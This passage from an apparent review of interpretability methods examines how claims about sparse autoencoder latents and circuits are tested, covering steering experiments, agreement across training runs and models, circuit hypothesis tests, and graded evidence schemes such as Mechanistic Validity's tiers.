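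The steering results are more independent, because the search didn't use them. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, for all four types. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly. The researchers had found both latents in the base model, so the effect carried over to a version further trained as a chatbot. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

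These results provide convergent evidence that the latents affect refusals across entity types. However, the steering was very strong, with an added vector around twice as long as the model's own activations, so it may do more than the latent normally does. Discriminant evidence would have to show that adding the vector doesn't make the model refuse questions that mention no entity, such as arithmetic problems.

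The latents labelled "known" might track how familiar a name looks rather than whether the model can recall facts about it. Discarding the intermediate entities removed many of the cases that could distinguish these hypotheses. A better test would compare common names for which the model can recall no facts with rare names for which it can recall several.

### Recurrence across training runs and models

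A feature can also recur when researchers train the autoencoder again or study another model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured agreement between autoencoders that differ only in the randomness of their training. Their method pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs so that the average similarity is as high as possible. With aᵢ and bⱼ as the decoder directions and n as the number of latents, the score is

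$$C = \frac{1}{n}\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|a_i^\top b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where M is a one-to-one matching. Identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their latents.

On the language model Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with dictionaries of 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 for agreement, while random directions would score about 0.15. Song and colleagues got the 0.80 by choosing the settings that gave the highest agreement. Within that overall score, similarity varied widely with how common the latents were, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

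A language model gave more similar descriptions to latents with more similar directions. On a scale from 1 to 10, their similarity rose from 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs of latents to 8.3 for the best-matched. This shows that the descriptions are repeatable, but two similar descriptions can both be wrong. For example, if a latent for exclamation marks occurs in both runs, a language model may describe it as a latent for praise both times.

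Retraining also doesn't remove the causes of systematic mistakes. Both runs use the same activations and sparsity penalty, so if the penalty favours absorbing "starts with S" into a latent for "short", it does so in both. Song and colleagues caution that consistency doesn't replace checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

A feature's failure to recur across runs isn't decisive either. In one artificial dataset, the autoencoders had twice as many latents as there were true features. Each run recovered the features well, with a score of 0.95 against the true directions, but the runs scored only 0.77 against each other. When several latents can represent the same feature, different runs may represent it with different but equally good latents.

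Agreement between different models rules out more coincidences, but it similarly doesn't settle what a feature means. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of latents for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is supposed to represent the same thing in all four. Training encourages this by making the models select the same latents and reconstruct each other's activations.

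They evaluated the descriptions with FADE, the set of four measures by Puri and colleagues. When a description was clear for at least one model, its clarity averaged 0.85 across all four models, so descriptions often applied to more than one model. But under their main labelling method, only 10.6% of description–model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. Separate autoencoders did no better, at 4% to 10%, so the low figure isn't specific to the shared dictionary.

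Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's scores in one model with its scores in another. The measures of what latents respond to agreed much better between models than the measure of their effects.

| FADE measure | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.93 |
| Responsiveness | 0.92 |
| Purity | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness (effect of steering) | 0.37 |

Part of this gap may come from noise in the faithfulness scores, which depend on the best of several steering strengths. A separate measure of effects, the output score by Arad and colleagues, had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that two models may use the same latent differently even when it responds to similar text in both.

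The strong agreement about inputs also comes partly from the training, which rewards the models for using the same latents. All four models could share a latent for a property that only tends to occur alongside the one in its description. For example, if ungrammatical sentences in the test data usually contain an unexpected word, a latent for unexpected words could recur in every model and training run.

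## Graded verdicts instead of pass or fail

A conjunctive test has only two outcomes, so a feature that narrowly misses one threshold gets the same verdict as one that fails every criterion. Some researchers therefore prefer graded verdicts, which record how strong the evidence is for each part of a claim. Grades make it easier to see which evidence is missing, but they usually depend on thresholds too.

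### Refutations and near misses

One argument for a strict pass-or-fail rule is that a hypothesis is false if any prediction it implies is false, even if its other predictions hold. For example, the claim that a latent affects only sentiment is false if ablating the latent also ruins the model's arithmetic. Fixed thresholds also stop researchers from describing every mixed result as partial support.

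But this argument works only for criteria that the hypothesis implies, and the weaker claim that the latent affects sentiment doesn't imply selectivity. The thresholds can also be arbitrary. With Hardy and Padó's tolerance of 0.05 for side effects on grammatical sentences, 3 of the 13 phenomena in their GPT-2 table pass. Five would pass with a tolerance of 0.1, and 11 with 0.25. Under the published rule, control and raising (a change of −0.088) gets the same failing verdict as island effects (−0.735).

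Confidence intervals help separate such cases. A feature meets a criterion if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold, and fails it if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is unresolved. The researcher can confirm the hypothesis when the feature meets every criterion, reject it when the feature fails any of them, and otherwise report which results are unresolved. Only the rejection rule needs a Bonferroni correction, because rejecting on any one of several failures gives several chances of a mistaken rejection.

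### Joint criteria for circuits

Researchers have used joint criteria for longer in work on *circuits*, small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the rest of the model can't do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary connections.

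For the first ideal, they compared the circuit's score with the whole model's score on each input. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes unless the data refute

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The circuit should therefore beat the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. For the second ideal, they removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining network's score was statistically independent of the full model's. For the third, they added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing an original connection with that of removing an added one.

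| Circuit | Preserves behaviour | Contains all the relevant information | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

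The synthetic circuits served as positive controls because they come from programs compiled into transformers. None of the four circuits discovered in trained models passed all three tests.

The circuits did better on more lenient tests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The greater-than circuit is further from minimal than the indirect-object circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model, but only about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's.

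The strict test of preserved behaviour can give odd results because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model, without measuring by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input would fail, while one that scores 10 points higher on half the inputs and 10 points lower on the other half would pass. Passing any of the three tests means only that the data did not refute the ideal, so passing is easier with small samples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their first two tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

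Later work changed both the statistics and what is tested. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the researcher tests a causal claim by sampling inputs and interventions, scoring each result, and estimating the average score with an uncertainty that remains valid even if they keep checking. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires the researcher to register a prediction before generating the test data. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), sets out axioms for judging whether a description of a network's parts also approximates what those parts compute together.

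Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found with different groups of inputs in five Pythia models. Circuits from the same group had more components in common, but shared connections played very similar roles even across groups. For these connections alone, the patterns of estimated influence over token positions had a cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.990. Two circuits may therefore fail a strict overlap test even though they partly describe the same mechanism.

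### Matching the evidence to the claim

Another approach is to grade each claim separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims about autoencoder features and describe three levels of evidence for each.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A label based only on selected examples | Correct predictions of when the feature fires on new texts | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and a description that doesn't fit similar features |
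| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, and checks for confounds and leaked data |
| Mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Meaningful counterfactuals, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible routes |
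| Control | A few selected successes | An improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Matched baselines for selection and steering, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Each grade applies to a claim under stated conditions, not to a whole paper, so the same study can provide weak evidence for a mechanism and stronger evidence for a description.

Two examples from the survey show why the requirements in the last column are so demanding. In a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, steering with an autoencoder scored 42.3, while a simple difference of means on the original activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the autoencoder, but 42.3 is much less impressive beside the simpler method's score. In a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, F1 improved by 37.19 points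 with one prompt template and 2.96 with another, so a researcher who tried only the first would have greatly overestimated how well the method works.

The table leaves the reader to decide how large an effect must be and which grade applies when a study has run two of the three tests for stronger evidence of a mechanism. It also has no column for evidence against a claim, even though a well-designed experiment that refutes a description is stronger evidence than a careless one that supports it.

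Even the strongest causal grade depends on assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from its measurements. Lin and Liu want researchers to state those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For the sentiment latent, one such assumption is that the edited activations still resemble those the model normally produces.

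### Profiles and the weakest link

Mechanistic Validity is a website with 27 criteria for judging claims about how neural networks work, grouped under five kinds of validity. Its main pages don't name an author, and it appears to have no accompanying paper. The taxonomy is marked as last updated on 16 May 2026.

| Validity | Question | Examples of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the proposed entity a coherent concept? | Falsifiability, minimality |
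| Measurement | Is the measuring method trustworthy? | Reliability, calibration |
| Internal | Does the component do what the claim says? | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity |
| External | Does the result hold under other conditions? | Robustness, other model architectures |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the description? | Excluding alternatives, stating the scope |

Barez and colleagues propose a similar profile with five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* reject a single summary score because two claims with the same total can have different strengths and weaknesses.

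However, the project also assigns each claim to one of five tiers. As Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* define them, a *Proposed* claim is precise and has some supporting measurement. *Causally suggestive* adds evidence of necessity, with a random control of matched size. *Mechanistically supported* adds sufficiency, specificity and replication, among other things. *Triangulated* requires agreement between methods with different assumptions, and *Validated* requires a complete account within a stated scope. If c is the highest tier that each kind of validity permits, the claim's tier is

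$$T = \min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5)$$

A claim with ceilings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 is therefore in tier 1, although its average is 3.4. The tier is still a summary score, on a five-step scale. Each step is also a conjunctive test, because a claim moves up only when it meets every condition for the next tier. A claim that narrowly misses stays in its current tier, with a note about the partial evidence.

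The tiers improve on a single pass or fail because each verdict specifies what evidence is missing, and because there are two further verdicts outside the ranking. *Underdetermined* means several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. *Disconfirmed* means the evidence contradicts the claim, for example because a specific prediction failed. The *disconfirmed* verdict separates false claims from those nobody has tested properly.

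The Mechanistic Validity website ranks the verdicts inconsistently. *The Five Validity Types* places *Triangulated* below *Mechanistically supported*, while the definitions above place it higher. It also states that no published paper has reached *Validated*, but the definitions page assigns that tier to an analysis of a small transformer trained on modular addition. Two people using the site could reasonably give the same claim different grades.

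Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the evidence for the indirect object identification circuit, which is more informative than reporting three failures. It rates necessity and sufficiency as the strongest internal evidence, specificity and control of confounds as the weakest, and evidence from other conditions as weak overall. Even the sufficiency result depends on the ablation method. According to Mechanistic Validity, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit's score falls below 0.5 when the ablated components take values from other inputs instead of their average values.

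The *Case Study* of autoencoder features in Mechanistic Validity rates them as a class. It finds the evidence weak for all five kinds of validity and places most features at *Proposed*, with the strongest approaching *Causally suggestive*. The main open questions are whether another method or training run would find the same features, and whether their labels are right. Lee and colleagues are similarly cautious, rating autoencoders "maybe" on falsifiability and predictability and "no" on reproducibility. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards.

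The case study understates how much researchers have tested. It describes specificity and off-target effects as untested, but Bricken and colleagues measured the specificity of their Arabic-script latent, and the study of memorised personal details measured side effects on medical exam questions. Song and colleagues tested reproducibility and found close agreement between training runs for common latents. These results don't validate the typical latent, but they show that a verdict on the whole class is a poor guide to any one feature.

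### Scores on several axes

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what researchers want to use a dictionary for. They want its latents to be *atomic interpretable units*, the basic terms in which a person can explain the model's behaviour. They derive five criteria from this goal:

- Non-redundancy: two latents don't represent the same concept.
- Completeness: the latents cover all the relevant concepts.
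- Monosemanticity: each latent represents one concept.
- No dead units: every latent is active on some inputs.
- Per-input sparsity: only a few latents are active at once.

The first four criteria describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and the fifth keeps explanations short enough to understand. Most of these are properties of a whole dictionary, so they can't settle a hypothesis about one latent, whereas FADE scores features individually. Zhang and Wang call the criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because a good set of units may include some that the model doesn't use for a given task.

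They relate the criteria to SAEBench, a benchmark with eight measures of autoencoder quality. Many existing measures depend on several criteria at once, so you can't tell from a low score which criterion is at fault. A conjunctive test that includes two such measures may also count the same fault twice.

Average scores can also hide faults in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang define a latent's *dominance* on an input as its share of the total activation:

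$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In the median dictionary studied, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. If all latents contributed equally, ten would supply only 0.25% in a dictionary of 4,000, about the smallest size tested, and less in larger ones. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than others.

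Suppose 990 of a dictionary's 1,000 latents have an interpretability score of 0.9 and supply 70% of the activation, while the other ten score 0.5 and supply 30%. The plain average is 0.896, but the average weighted by activation is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.8, the dictionary would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

Sparser dictionaries tended to have higher dominance, including in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and architecture for GPT-2 small. Improving sparsity may therefore make monosemanticity worse where it matters most. These two findings don't establish that directly, because sparser dictionaries could have more dominant latents without having less interpretable ones.

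A negative correlation between two criteria would make a conjunction much harder to satisfy. Suppose half of all dictionaries meet each criterion, and the underlying scores are normally distributed with correlation r. The share that meets both is

$$P = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% if r = 0 but only 17% if r = −0.5. With three criteria and a correlation of −0.5 between each pair, the three standardised scores always add up to zero, so no dictionary can be above average on all three.

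More data can fix low joint power, but here it would only show more clearly that the dictionaries can't meet all the criteria. The researcher could try another kind of autoencoder, or publish the trade-off and let readers choose a compromise. They would also need to measure how the criteria correlate among the things they intend to test, because two criteria can conflict across dictionaries and still correlate positively among the latents of a single dictionary.

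### Two latents under each scheme

Two hypothetical sentiment latents each pass two of three criteria. On new reviews, including hard negatives, each has a ROC-AUC of 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9. Ablating either one lowers the model's preference for "good" over "bad" by 0.8, above the required 0.5, while ablating random directions of the same size has almost no effect. The third criterion requires the average log-probability of correct factual answers to change by less than 0.1. The change is −0.12 for latent A (90% interval −0.15 to −0.09) and −1.5 for latent B (−1.6 to −1.4).

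| Scheme | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Pass, fail or unresolved | Unresolved | Fails selectivity |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | Moderate evidence for description and mechanism | The same |
| Mechanistic Validity | Causally suggestive, with sufficiency untested | Causally suggestive at most, and not specific to sentiment |
| Zhang and Wang | No score for either effect | The same |

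The description doesn't reach the survey's highest grade because the researcher hasn't checked whether it also fits similar latents. There is also no evidence for control, since the researcher hasn't used either latent to improve performance on a task. B's side effect doesn't lower its grade for mechanism, because moderate evidence requires only a targeted edit with the predicted effect.

Mechanistic Validity requires an edit to change the target behaviour substantially more than unrelated behaviour. A's effect on sentiment is almost seven times its side effect, so A could meet this requirement even though it misses the fixed margin. B changes factual answers nearly twice as much as it changes sentiment. The hypothesis that B affects only sentiment would therefore be *Disconfirmed*, but the hypothesis that B affects sentiment among other things could remain *Causally suggestive*.

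Neither the survey's grades nor Zhang and Wang's criteria distinguish a slight side effect from a severe one. Mechanistic Validity's verdict on B depends on the wording of the hypothesis. Whichever scheme the researcher uses, readers need the exact claim, the thresholds and the three measurements with their intervals.
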